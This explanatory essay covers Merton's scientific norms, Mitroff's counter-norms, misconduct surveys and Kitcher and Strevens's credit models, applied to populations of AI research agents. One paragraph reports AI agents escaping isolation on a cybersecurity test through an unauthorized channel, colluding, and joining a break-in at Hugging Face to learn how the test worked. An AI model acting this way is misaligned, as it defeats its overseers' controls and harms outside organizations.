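# Scientific norms and credit rules in populations of AI researchers

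## Merton's norms and the reward system of science

The norms of science are mostly unwritten rules of conduct that scientists expect one another to follow, such as publishing what they find, judging claims by their evidence, and letting other people check their work. The reward system of science is how a scientific community gives recognition, most of which goes to whoever announces a discovery first. Robert K. Merton, an American sociologist who taught at Columbia University from 1941 to 1979, set the terms in which people still discuss both subjects. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have disagreed ever since over how much of science's success comes from the norms and how much from the competition for recognition.

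By 2026 the disagreement mattered in practice, because companies and university groups were setting hundreds or thousands of AI agents (language models that use tools and work in a loop) to work together on research problems, and had to decide which rules of human science to build in. Those rules developed among people with careers, rivals and different teachers, all of which agents running on the same model lack unless someone arranges them.

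### The four norms

Merton (1942) wrote *The Normative Structure of Science* after the Nazi government had purged the German universities. He took the goal of science to be "the extension of certified knowledge" and asked which rules of conduct serve it. No written code existed, so he inferred four rules from scientists' habits, their writing about the scientific spirit, and their indignation when a colleague broke a rule.

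Universalism requires the scientific community to judge claims by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, regardless of who makes the claims. Merton's example is the Haber process, the industrial method of making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Fritz Haber came from a Jewish family, but a Nuremberg decree could not invalidate his process. The norm also covers entry to the profession. When the Royal Society hesitated to admit John Graunt, a tradesman who had studied population figures, Charles II told its fellows to admit him and any other such tradesmen they found.

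Under Merton's norm of communism, findings belong to the community. The discoverer has a duty to disclose them and keeps no rights over them beyond recognition. BITSS's *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos* notes that many scientists now say "communality" to avoid the political associations. The standard example of a violation is Henry Cavendish, who worked out the law of force between electric charges in the 1770s but left it unpublished, so Coulomb had to rediscover it. Merton remarks that scientists condemn such silence even when there is no ulterior motive.

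Merton's norm of disinterestedness does not require scientists to have pure motives. He thought they had many kinds of motives, and that science was distinguished by "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives". Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, likewise treats the norm as a feature of institutions rather than a trait of individual scientists. Cold fusion illustrates this control. In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop cell. Whatever the two men hoped to gain, other laboratories tried the experiment, most of them failed to reproduce it, and within weeks the claim had lost most of its support among physicists. Merton explained the rarity of fraud in the same way. He saw no evidence that scientists are more honest than other people, and thought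 fraud was rare because experts check one another's work. His picture of a science almost free of fraud looks too optimistic today, but such checking could still limit fraud, even if less than he supposed.

The last norm, organized skepticism, requires the community to suspend judgment on every claim until it has examined the evidence and logic. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from Geneva seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The group asked other physicists to look for an error. The main cause was a badly connected optical cable, and neighbouring detectors measured speeds consistent with the speed of light.

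### Priority and the iron rule

Under the norm of communism, discoverers give up nearly all rights to their discoveries and keep only esteem, which depends on publication. Merton observed in 1942 that this makes quarrels over who came first a normal response, as when Newton's and Leibniz's supporters fought over the calculus. His 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, argues that such disputes are too common, and involve too many otherwise modest people, to be explained by vanity. It attributes them instead to an institution that prizes originality and rewards it with recognition. The quarrels stem from the priority rule, under which a community gives all or nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it public first.

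In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens describes an "iron rule" that requires scientists to appeal only to empirical tests when they argue in public, though in private they may follow beauty, faith or a philosophical hunch. Merton had counted empirical evidence among the technical norms of science, but Strevens makes it a limit on what anyone may offer as an argument.

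### Norms as functions

Merton belonged to structural functionalism, a school of sociology that explains a practice by what it does for the social system around it. The blog *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes his treatment of multiple discoveries, in which several scientists independently find the same thing. Merton pointed out that this apparently wasteful duplication helps to confirm the discovery and makes the field more likely to take it up promptly.

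The same approach works for a norm. Its function is what it does for the community's knowledge, and one can find it by imagining the norm gone and identifying the failure that follows. Without communism, results go unshared, and other people repeat the work or build without it. The second step is to ask what else could prevent that failure. An employer who owns the notebooks could, as could an instrument that posts every measurement to a public archive. Patents can also serve this function, although Merton regarded them as the opposite of communism because they give the holder an exclusive right to use an invention or withhold it. He reports that some scientists had begun patenting their own work to make sure that the public could use it.

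Whether a norm is replaceable in this way depends on how it works. Merton wrote that the norms bind scientists both because they are efficient and because scientists believe them right and good: "They are moral as well as technical prescriptions." He says that expediency and morality coincide in the rule that careers should be open to talent. Anything with the same effect could replace a purely technical norm. But members follow a moral norm partly because they would feel ashamed to break it, and a substitute that only polices behaviour would lose that part of the effect. Merton saw no need to choose between the two accounts, because human scientists have both consciences and colleagues who punish them, and these mostly encourage the same behaviour.

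From the 1970s, sociologists argued that the norms did not describe how scientists behave, having found secrecy and stubbornness in the laboratories they visited. *Merton Redux*, a spring 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, instead reads the norms as a prescription for institutions, which Merton wrote with the destruction of German science in mind. One can study what the norms do without settling this dispute, because a norm that scientists often break may still be useful when they follow it, and its absence may still do harm.

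### Motive problems and knowledge problems

The norms address two kinds of failure. Motive problems arise because members of a community want different things, as when a chemist hides a result so that a rival cannot use it. Knowledge problems can occur even when all members want the same thing. For example, ten chemists who trust one another completely may agree on the same wrong answer because they all used the same faulty reagent.

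Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, makes nearly the same distinction, drawing on the social sciences. Political economists ask how rules keep people contributing to a common good when each could free-ride, while social epistemologists ask how a group that already cooperates can avoid reinforcing its own errors. Solving one problem can worsen the other. For example, more sharing counters secrecy, but formal models show that it can also make a community settle on one answer too early.

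We can sort the norms by asking which failures would remain if every member's only goal were for the community to learn the truth.

| Norm or rule | Failure it prevents | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | The community accepts or rejects claims because of who makes them, and shuts out capable people | Both. Members favour their own side; members without favourites still use a famous name as a shortcut |
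| Communism | Results stay hidden, and others repeat the work or build without it | Both, mostly motive. Members hide results from rivals; a willing member may not realise who needs a result |
| Disinterestedness | Members get ahead by fraud, cliques or inflated claims | Motive |
| Organized skepticism | False claims enter the record, and later work rests on them | Both. Checking is laborious and earns little; checkers may share the author's blind spot |
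| Priority rule | Researchers sit on results, or crowd onto one approach | Both. Members need a reason to publish early; members with a common aim may still all pick the approach that looks best |
| Iron rule | Disputes turn on taste or authority, and nobody makes the tedious measurements | Both. Members prefer easier ways to win; sincere members find different things plausible and cannot settle it by talk |

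Some of these entries are debatable. Cavendish had no obvious rival to hide from, so his silence is hard to classify, and economists who model the priority rule disagree about how well it spreads researchers over competing approaches. But if all members of a community wanted the same thing, only disinterestedness would become unnecessary. The other five would still be at least partly needed.

### Populations of AI researchers

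A research population is a large number of AI agents that do research at once and can use one another's results. Several existed by the autumn of 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two that produced widely discussed mathematics. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had coordinated about sixty subordinate agents and proved that more than 66 per cent of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis satisfy it. The previous best was about 42 per cent. In September, OpenAI announced that some ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and produced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, accepted the proof after a further 17 hours of work, but mathematicians had not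 finished reviewing it when the paper was written.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a population of about ten thousand AI agents with its own institutions. A few hundred agents act as principal investigators, each with a name, a research approach and a record, and each funded investigator directs roughly a hundred other agents. Investigators compete for grants from one pool of credit. Credit is whatever a community gives for a contribution. Among human scientists it is mainly recognition, but in Research City it is an amount of computing, counted in dollars. A human "mayor" sets the size of the pool and writes the calls for proposals but assigns no tasks. One lab, asked to improve the way language models learn, reported a method that reaches the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing. Other labs in the city have tested the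 underlying claim and do not all agree, and nobody outside the city has reviewed the papers.

Many members of such populations are copies, which are running instances of the same trained model that differ only in context (the text each one works from), tools and role. Copies differ from human scientists in ways that matter for every row of the table.

A young chemist who fakes a spectrum risks decades of future work, but an AI agent has no career to lose, and its operator can delete, replace or rename a copy at any time. Törnberg concludes that reputation and punishment have much less effect on agents, and that responsibility has to rest with the people or organizations who operate them, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. Research City instead gives its principal investigators something like a career, with lasting identities and reputations that a funding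 panel may or may not see.

Copies also take little effort to make, and so does what they write. One small call in Research City drew close to a hundred proposals, because applying took the agents almost none of the labour that limits how often human scientists apply. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who gave their own groups of agents a field but no ideas, estimate that they would need months to fully review a few weeks' output. Organized skepticism has always taken a lot of work, and it now has to keep up with this faster production.

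Shared training makes the multiple discoveries that interested Merton weaker evidence that a result is correct. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95 per cent of 4,000 research ideas from a language model were duplicates of one another. When two chemists with different teachers reach the same result, each is some evidence that the other got it right, but two copies of a model may agree because they inherited the same mistake. Statisticians call the tendency to be wrong on the same cases correlated error, and the more of it a population has, the weaker the evidence its agreement provides.

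Finally, a copy of a model remembers its earlier work only if someone gives it a memory, such as a file of notes. In one Research City project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, treated another lab's experiment as its own earlier work and cited the results. In a human laboratory, this would look like theft and would be punished with disgrace. But when an agent knows its past only from records, an honest mistake is at least as plausible, and a provenance record (a log of which model, operator, data and steps produced a result) would do more good than a penalty.

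Copies of a model may cooperate without being rewarded for it, because they share the same training, but they can also disobey the people who set them to work. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test found an unauthorized channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries and divided the labour without any priority rule to reward them. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the test worked. Designers who make agents compete for one pool of computing, as in Research City, may also bring back the rivalry that common training had removed.

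Could training alone enable one AI system to do for knowledge what norms and credit rules do among human scientists, or would someone still need to design incentives and disclosure rules for many copies of that system?

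## The view that norms work because scientists hold them as binding

Merton thought that scientists learn the norms from what their teachers say and do, and that their colleagues enforce them by punishing serious violations. To varying degrees, scientists also internalize the norms and hold themselves to them even when nobody is watching. Merton called the result a "scientific conscience". A doctoral student who sees her supervisor throw away a month of measurements because of one contaminated sample learns an unwritten standard, and years later she may feel uneasy about keeping bad data of her own.

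Merton's evidence for a scientific conscience included the way scientists react to violations of norms. In October 1914, ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Fritz Haber and Max Planck, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in the war. In the quarrel that followed, scientists on both sides disparaged the enemy's research, which broke the norm of universalism. But they also accused each other of nationalistic bias, and Merton pointed out that this is an insult only among people who think scientists should be free of such bias. A weakness of the argument is that he can count both obedience to a norm and outrage at disobedience as evidence for the norm. A violation that scientists noticed but did not mind would count against him.

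### Disinterestedness without unusual honesty

Merton expected conscience and punishment to work together to keep scientists' conduct disinterested, whatever their private motives. Once the institution demands disinterested conduct, a scientist who inflates a result risks punishment by her colleagues and, if she has internalized the norm, a bad conscience. Punishment requires somebody who can check the result, but guilt can deter her even when nobody can.

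Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science mainly to checking by peers. He thought checking worked better in science than in medicine or law, where patients and clients usually cannot judge the work they pay for. He expected more abuse of expert authority wherever scientists dealt mainly with the public and escaped the control of their peers. He also named some self-serving tactics, such as forming cliques and publishing many trivial papers. Checking does little to prevent these tactics, since a trivial paper can be true.

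The case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, supports Merton's explanation more than his optimism. Stapel invented data for more than fifty papers before three junior researchers reported him in 2011. Other psychologists could have repeated his experiments and asked for his raw data, but for years they seldom did either, so he had little to fear. His conscience evidently did not stop him. The three who reported him had more to lose than to gain by accusing a powerful professor in their own field. Punishment depends on someone being willing to start it, so a community may need people whose conscience leads them to report misconduct, even when the offender's conscience has failed to prevent it.

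### Universalism and blind review

Universalism often conflicts with scientists' loyalties outside science. Under the Nazis, some German physicists contrasted a practical "Aryan" science with a dogmatic, formal science they attributed to Jews. Merton noticed that they still felt obliged to argue that the people they excluded were bad at science. He took this as lip service to universalism, which shows that people can affirm the norm while breaking it.

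A reader can also favour a famous name without meaning to, so scientific journals can use double-blind review, which hides the authors' names from referees. Jürgen Huber and colleagues measured the effect of names in 2022, using a finance paper that the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith had written with a little-known junior researcher. Some referees saw only Smith's name, some only the junior researcher's, and others no name. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw the junior researcher's.

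Few of those referees would have said that a Nobel laureate's name makes a paper better. Hiding the name doesn't change their principles, but it removes the information they would need to favour a famous author. The protection is limited, because editors usually know who wrote a paper, and readers choose what to read partly by name once it is published. Some scientists defend that habit because nobody can check every paper, and an author's record is some evidence of whether the next result will hold up.

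### The Apollo scientists and the counter-norms

In 1969 Ian Mitroff, an engineer by training who had moved to the University of Pittsburgh's business school, had an unusually good chance to watch scientists react to new evidence. Astronauts had just brought back the first rocks from the Moon, and scientists disagreed about whether the Moon had split off from the Earth, formed beside it or arrived from elsewhere. Mitroff interviewed scientists working on such questions, speaking to each of them four times between Apollo missions. The American Institute of Physics counts 271 interviews with 43 scientists in *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists, 1969-1972* (2008).

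Mitroff asked scientists in the lunar programme which colleagues were most committed to their own theories and least likely to give them up because of the Apollo data. In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, a report for NASA, Mitroff says the same three names kept coming up. The scientists then rated those three, two other colleagues and themselves on ten scales, such as biased to impartial and creative to unimaginative. They described the three as biased and aggressive, but also as brilliant and highly creative, and often named them as the programme's outstanding scientists. Over three years, the scientists saw almost no change in the three men's positions on the theories the men were known for.

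Many scientists did not mind this violation. Nearly all interviewees laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer, and several argued that a good scientist ought to be committed. One thought that bias ensured somebody would argue each side of a question. Another said that nobody listens to a scientist who makes only neutral statements, and a third that "you have to ride a horse to the end of the road." But some would have been happy to see their most speculative colleagues leave science, and the interviewees did not accept cheating. One who defended commitment said that a good scientist will still change his theory if most of the evidence goes against it.

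Mitroff (1974) concluded from such remarks, in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists*, that science has a second set of norms that oppose Merton's. Particularism, for example, opposes universalism by allowing scientists to judge a claim by who makes it. Secrecy opposes communism, and stubborn commitment to one's own ideas opposes the detachment that organized skepticism requires. Mitroff argued that science needs both sets and that each limits the other.

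*Norms and ideology in science* (1976), by the British sociologist Michael Mulkay, sets out Mitroff's reasons for thinking that the counter-norms are useful. Scientists save time by reading mainly the colleagues they trust. Researchers who keep a result secret can make sure it is right before anyone else claims it. Commitment gives people the energy to finish long projects that keep going wrong.

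These are plausible benefits, but the interviews cannot show that science would do worse without the counter-norms. Mitroff granted that many of his interviewees' reasons might be rationalizations. His ratings measured reputations, and he had no comparison group of less stubborn scientists working on the same problem. He also studied a field without an accepted theory. *The Ethos of Science Revisited* (Stehr, 1978) points out that Mitroff limited his claim for this reason and suggested that the counter-norms dominate when a problem is ill-structured and the conventional norms when it is well-structured.

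Later events in lunar science give his view some support. By the mid-1980s most specialists had moved to a fourth account of the Moon's origin, in which a body roughly the size of Mars struck the young Earth and the debris formed the Moon. A. G. W. Cameron, one of Mitroff's interviewees, had helped develop it. The field therefore abandoned its old theories even though some of its leading members were stubborn. It is harder to say whether their stubbornness helped. It would have helped only if they disagreed with one another and enough of their colleagues remained open to persuasion.

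### Mulkay's objection and the functionalist reply

Mulkay thought that Mitroff's interviews undermined the idea that norms govern what scientists do. If every rule has an opposite that scientists also accept, they can find a principle to justify almost anything they do. A chemist who holds back a result can call herself careful, while a rival can call her secretive. Mulkay concluded that the norms and counter-norms are a vocabulary that scientists use to describe, praise and excuse conduct. He called Merton's norms an ideology because scientists use this flattering half of the vocabulary to explain to outsiders why science should govern itself.

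He supported this with an argument about rewards. In his view, a norm is part of an institution only if the institution rewards people for following it, and science mainly rewards published findings that other researchers can use. Scientists write research papers in an impersonal style that leaves out their own conduct, so a reader usually cannot tell whether they shared their data or hoarded it. Even a reader who knew would have a reason to overlook bad conduct, because refusing to use a sound result would put her own work at a disadvantage. A small 1960 study of university scientists, which Stehr cites, is consistent with this argument because it found no association between endorsing the norms and how much a scientist published.

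Mulkay also questioned universalism as an explanation. By the 1970s sociologists had found that recognition favoured people at elite universities whatever the quality of their work, and that sex, race and class affected who could become a scientist. Even where physicists did judge one another's findings impersonally, he argued, they were simply applying the technical standards of their specialty, so the term "universalism" explained nothing until those standards were specified.

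The argument about rewards is strong, but it leaves out punishment. Drivers aren't rewarded for stopping at red lights, but most stop, and those who don't can be fined. Scientists likewise aren't rewarded for having honest data, but a scientist caught inventing data can lose her job and have her papers retracted. This defence works best for fraud, where the offence is clear and the penalty heavy. It works less well for sharing data or staying open-minded, because colleagues rarely punish small failures to do either.

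Stehr makes the main functionalist reply, that Mulkay considered only controls imposed from outside. People who have internalized a norm follow it without being rewarded, so a lack of rewards does not show that the norm is missing. Harriet Zuckerman, a sociologist who worked closely with Merton, made a related point, which *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* quotes: "norms are, of course, not behavior." They are standards that people consider when they act and apply when they judge others. Functionalists can also accept counter-norms, since Merton had argued that institutions are built around conflicting pairs of norms. He criticized Mitroff for exaggerating the subjective side of research and neglecting how it interacts with the objective side.

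This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test. If a norm can exist even when scientists break it or aren't rewarded for following it, then evidence for the norm has to come from what scientists say they believe, and researchers still have to find out how much those beliefs affect conduct.

### What scientists endorse and what they do

The best-known attempt to compare scientists' ideals with their behaviour is *Normative dissonance in science*. Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007) surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), asking which norms and counter-norms scientists should follow, which they followed themselves and which other scientists typically followed. Most respondents subscribed to the norms. The largest gap was between these ideals and their descriptions of other scientists, whom they saw, on average, as following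 the counter-norms more than the norms.

Respondents may have judged their colleagues too harshly and themselves too leniently. Neuroscience News reported on a later survey with more than 11,000 responses, in which 44 per cent of researchers said they followed good research practice better than most others and only 1 per cent said they did worse. But some of the distrust was justified. The Minnesota team behind the NIH survey also asked anonymously about misconduct. The journalist Maura Lerner reported that 33 per cent of the scientists admitted breaking at least one rule of research in the previous three years. Few admitted to falsifying research, and the other offences ranged from claiming credit for someone else's work to changing results under pressure from a sponsor.

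Scientists in the survey who described their fields as competitive also reported more behaviour that followed the counter-norms. Rivalry may widen the gap by making people secretive and self-interested, though disillusioned respondents might simply describe both their fields and their colleagues harshly. Martinson, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors*, found more admitted misbehaviour among scientists who felt that they had been treated unfairly. An institution may therefore weaken the norms it is trying to enforce if its members think it hands out rewards and penalties unjustly.

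Later work suggests support for the norms is uneven. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, a survey from 2024, small majorities of respondents supported communism, universalism and organized skepticism. Disinterestedness had less support. A small majority said researchers should change their research interests to get funding, and a larger majority said personal beliefs and values should at least sometimes influence intellectual work.

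*Why researchers cut corners* describes a similar difficulty with measuring disinterestedness. The survey used five questions for each of Merton's four norms and then tested statistically which answers went together. The ten questions that were kept formed groups for universalism, communism and organized skepticism, but not for disinterestedness. The questions may have been poor, but Merton would have had another explanation. He attributed disinterestedness to the institution's control over its members, so there is little reason to expect each of them to hold it as a consistent attitude.

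### Norms built into institutions

In their 2026 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Natalie Aviles and Janet Vertesi look for scientific norms in the procedures of American research agencies. Most NIH spending goes to university researchers whose proposals other scientists have judged, and NASA takes its priorities from a survey of the research community that the National Academies run once a decade. Agency staff also follow conflict-of-interest rules. These arrangements spread decisions among many people, so no single official can easily direct the science. Rules that exclude reviewers with a financial interest in a proposal also mean that fair review doesn't depend on those reviewers resisting temptation.

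Aviles and Vertesi also describe how, after January 2025, the second Trump administration began to centralize these decisions and cancelled grants that had passed peer review. Agency scientists reported alarm, anger and disorientation. Their reaction is some evidence for Merton's scientific conscience, because they were objecting to violations of rules that had often limited their own power. But their objections did not prevent the cancellations, and objecting became riskier when new employment rules removed protections for tenured staff and whistleblowers.

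Two responses in Issues in Science and Technology's *Autonomy Is the Pulsing Heart of Science* (2026) are more critical of the old system. One says that Merton's ethos is today "often honored in the breach". In the other, Daniel Lee Kleinman, a sociologist of science, observes that the norms failed to shield research from political interference. He adds that even before 2025, peer review let high-status scientists make poorly supported claims about priorities, methods and other people's trustworthiness with little challenge. Peer review is meant to serve universalism, but if nobody checks how it works, it can protect the scientists whose claims it should test.

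Scientists and AI agents can both endorse a norm and then break it. Evidence from humans suggests that whether people act on a norm depends heavily on who can detect a violation and how those people will respond. A language model that can explain and defend Merton's norms has shown only that it endorses them. Studies of human scientists cannot settle how well scientists would follow norms from conscience alone, because nearly everyone studied also had colleagues, an employer and a reputation to lose.

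## The view that competition for credit does the work

Some philosophers and economists think that rivalry among scientists explains much of science's success, whereas people who trust in conscience tend to see it as a threat to the norms. In their view, the desire for fame leads researchers to spread out over competing approaches to a problem, which they would not do if they simply followed the evidence. These philosophers and economists call this spread the division of cognitive labour, and they ask whether the priority rule produces a good division.

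### Kitcher's problem

Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) begins with the choice chemists faced in the 1780s between the phlogiston theory, in which burning things give off a substance, phlogiston, and Lavoisier's new chemistry, in which they combine with oxygen. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that at noon an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If all chemists follow the evidence, the whole profession supports phlogiston in the morning and abandons it as soon as the news has spread. Each chemist behaves reasonably, but a ruler who could assign chemists to theories would never put them all on one side of such a close question.

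Geologists faced a similar choice in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to prove that no force could move the continents. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their persistence, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

Du Toit could perhaps have worked on the theory without believing it, but Kitcher argues that a scientist who only wants true beliefs of her own has little reason to spend years on a theory she thinks is false. She has a reason if she wants the community to find the truth, whoever finds it, and considers what everyone else is doing. A community of honest truth-seekers could therefore fail to divide its labour well.

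Kitcher turns from theories to methods for the mathematics. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models, and everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist the better chance. So every chemist uses X-rays, and the problem remains unsolved because only model-building would have worked.

Kitcher describes each method by a return function, which gives the probability that the method succeeds when n people work on it. This probability is zero when nobody does, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling p, because some methods fail however many people try them. His simpler return function is

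P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. The first worker adds the most and each later worker adds less. Suppose that a community of N people has two methods with ceilings p₁ and p₂, of which p₁ is higher, and that at most one of them can succeed. The community then has the best chance when the number of people on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

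This leaves some people for the weaker method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Hedging is therefore worthwhile if the community is large, methods respond quickly to extra workers, or the two ceilings are close together.

His other return function is S-shaped, for methods that achieve little until enough people have joined:

P(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N² for n below kN, and P(n) = p from there on

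Here k is the fraction of the community that a method needs to reach its ceiling. If k is less than a half, the community can bring both methods to their ceilings and should do so. If k is 1 or more, everyone should work on the better method. If k is between a half and 1, the best division of the community depends on how close the two ceilings are.

The same reasoning applies to the chemists of 1787. Suppose the likelier theory is true with probability q₁ and the other with probability q₂. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount u₂ if the true theory overcomes its current difficulties, which happens with probability p. Dividing is better when p·u₂ exceeds (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If q₁ is 0.51 and q₂ is 0.49, that threshold is only 0.02u₁, so dividing is better unless u₂ or p is very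 small.

Kitcher then replaces the truth-seeking chemists with egoists who want a prize for finding the molecule's structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist considering a method is therefore like someone buying a lottery ticket, who has to think about how many other people hold tickets as well as whether the lottery will pay out. With n people on X-rays, one of them gains by switching to model-building if

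P₂(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > P₁(n) / n

When methods respond quickly and follow the simpler return function, the egoists settle near n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂). If the ceilings are 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, about two-thirds of the chemists use X-rays. When the ceilings are close, this division is nearly the best possible, although none of the chemists was aiming for it.

Egoists can also get stuck on one method if the return function is S-shaped. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hundred chemists are all using X-rays, that the chance of success is at most 0.5 with X-rays and 0.4 with the other method, and that either method needs thirty people to reach its ceiling. A chemist who stays has a 0.5 per cent chance of the prize. One who leaves alone has about a 0.13 per cent chance, because one person can do little with the other method. But if five leave together, each has about a 0.59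 per cent chance. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can change methods and take her students with her.

He also suggests that perseverance, national loyalty and political commitment could sometimes keep people on neglected approaches. Stubbornness may have kept the lunar scientists in Mitroff's study working on their own theories of the Moon in the same way. Competition for credit is therefore one way to divide labour, and the model gives no reason to think it is the only one.

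### Strevens on the priority rule

In Kitcher's story only one method can succeed, so it does not matter whether the prize goes only to the first discoverer. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens asked why scientists who come a close second should get nothing. As Rubin and Schneider explain in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2021), he splits the priority rule into two parts: scientists earn credit for what they achieve, not for effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement.

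The priority rule can seem wasteful. A chemist may work for ten years, finish a week after a rival and get no credit. A community could reward effort and talent instead, but then scientists would have little reason to prefer a promising programme to a hopeless one. It could also reward every programme according to its expected benefit. Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) compares that scheme with the priority rule, following Strevens's argument. Scientists would spread over several programmes under either scheme, but more of them would join the most promising ones under the priority rule, because a programme that will probably come second offers its members little.

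Strevens thinks this extra concentration suits science, because a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little. A second vaccine programme, for example, is mainly useful if the favourite fails. It should therefore have fewer people than it would if the benefits of two successes added up, as they do when two farms both have good harvests. The priority rule moves people towards the favourite. Strevens also thinks the rule is fair, because it rewards scientists in proportion to what they contribute to society, and on this account the runner-up has contributed almost nothing.

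He assumes that the first discovery is right, since otherwise a second one would still be useful. He also assumes that scientists know roughly how good each programme's prospects are and how many people have joined it, that credit goes to those who were actually first, and that credit within a winning programme is shared according to what each person contributed. He examines ways the rule might fail to allocate scientists well in *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013).

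### An invented example with ten researchers

In an invented example, ten researchers choose between two methods. Method A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.7^n) when n people work on it, and method B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.7^m) when m people work on it. These return functions are of Kitcher's simpler kind, but here the methods succeed or fail independently, so both can work.

With all ten on A, the chance of at least one success is 77.7 per cent. Moving one person to B raises it to 79.6 per cent, and moving a second raises it to 80.4 per cent, the maximum. Hedging thus modestly reduces the chance of complete failure, from 22.3 to 19.6 per cent, without adding anyone to the group.

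Suppose that each successful method earns one prize of credit, which its workers share equally. When all ten workers are on A, each can expect 7.8 per cent of a prize, and the first to move to B can expect 12 per cent. With eight on A and two on B, a worker on A can expect 9.4 per cent, or 8.8 after moving, and a worker on B can expect 10.2 per cent, or 8.5 after moving. Nobody gains by moving, so self-interest has led the workers to the best split.

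Now suppose that only the first method to succeed earns the prize, and that a coin toss decides which was first if both succeed. This greatly reduces what the two people on B can expect, because A will usually succeed too. Each now expects 6.4 per cent of the prize and could expect 8.0 per cent by switching to A. Once one of them switches, the other expects 7.4 per cent and could expect 7.8 per cent by following. All ten end up on A, and the group's chance of success falls back to 77.7 per cent.

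The result also depends on how members of a team divide the credit, so it doesn't show that Strevens had the effect backwards. Suppose a researcher's credit equals the amount she adds to her method's chance of earning the prize. If every success earns a prize, too many people now choose B, because the seventh or eighth person on A adds so little. If only the first success earns it, and A always finishes first when it works, two people return to A and restore the best split. But if a coin toss decides ties instead, nobody moves.

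| Which methods earn credit | How workers are paid | Where the ten settle (A and B) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; each person picks the better method | No credit | 10 and 0 | 77.7% |
| Every method that succeeds | Equal shares | 8 and 2 | 80.4% |
| Only the first, with a coin toss for ties | Equal shares | 10 and 0 | 77.7% |
| Every method that succeeds | By what each adds | 6 and 4 | 79.5% |
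| Only the first, and A is always faster | By what each adds | 8 and 2 | 80.4% |

Giving credit only for the first success draws more researchers to the most promising approach. This helps if too few were working on it, but does harm if there were already enough.

A planner who knew both curves could assign eight people to A and two to B without offering any credit. The researchers in these models know the curves too, so the models cannot show that competition works better than planning. At most, the models show that competition can do nearly as well as planning where nobody has the authority to assign people.

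Researchers who cared only about the discovery could also divide themselves well between the methods without competing for credit. If they chose one at a time, and each joined the method where she added most to the group's chance of success, eight would end up on A and two on the other method. If they could not see one another's choices, each could pick A with probability 0.8, and the group would succeed 79.7 per cent of the time. Ten copies of one AI model would need a procedure like one of these, because if they all reasoned alike they might all choose A.

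### What scientists know when they choose a programme

Real scientists rarely know a programme's return function or how many people have joined it. Kitcher assumes they know both, and defends this as an ordinary idealization, like assigning exact probabilities to theories. Scientists do have a rough sense of when an approach is overcrowded, or when it will fail unless more people take it up.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, tested how much such idealizations matter. They simulated individual scientists making their own choices, then weakened the assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models one after another. The original results did not hold up well, and under some conditions the simulated community did the opposite of what the models predict.

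Kitcher's defence would be enough if rough knowledge led to roughly the right division of researchers between methods. The ten-researcher example gives some reason to doubt this, since changing how the winners share credit can send everyone to one method. But the example also suggests that mistakes may do little harm, because the worst outcome in the table is less than three percentage points below the best. The loss would be larger only if the neglected method were a stronger alternative or the crowded one gained less from extra researchers.

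Credit might also make scientists work harder, apart from any effect on which programme they choose. *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (UC Irvine, 2016) describes an economic model of both effects and draws mixed conclusions.

### Neglected replication

Strevens's argument also assumes that the first discovery is correct. If it might be wrong, a second team that repeats the work is useful, because a matching result adds evidence and a different one may save other researchers years of work. Romero argues that in experimental science the priority rule leaves too few people doing replications.

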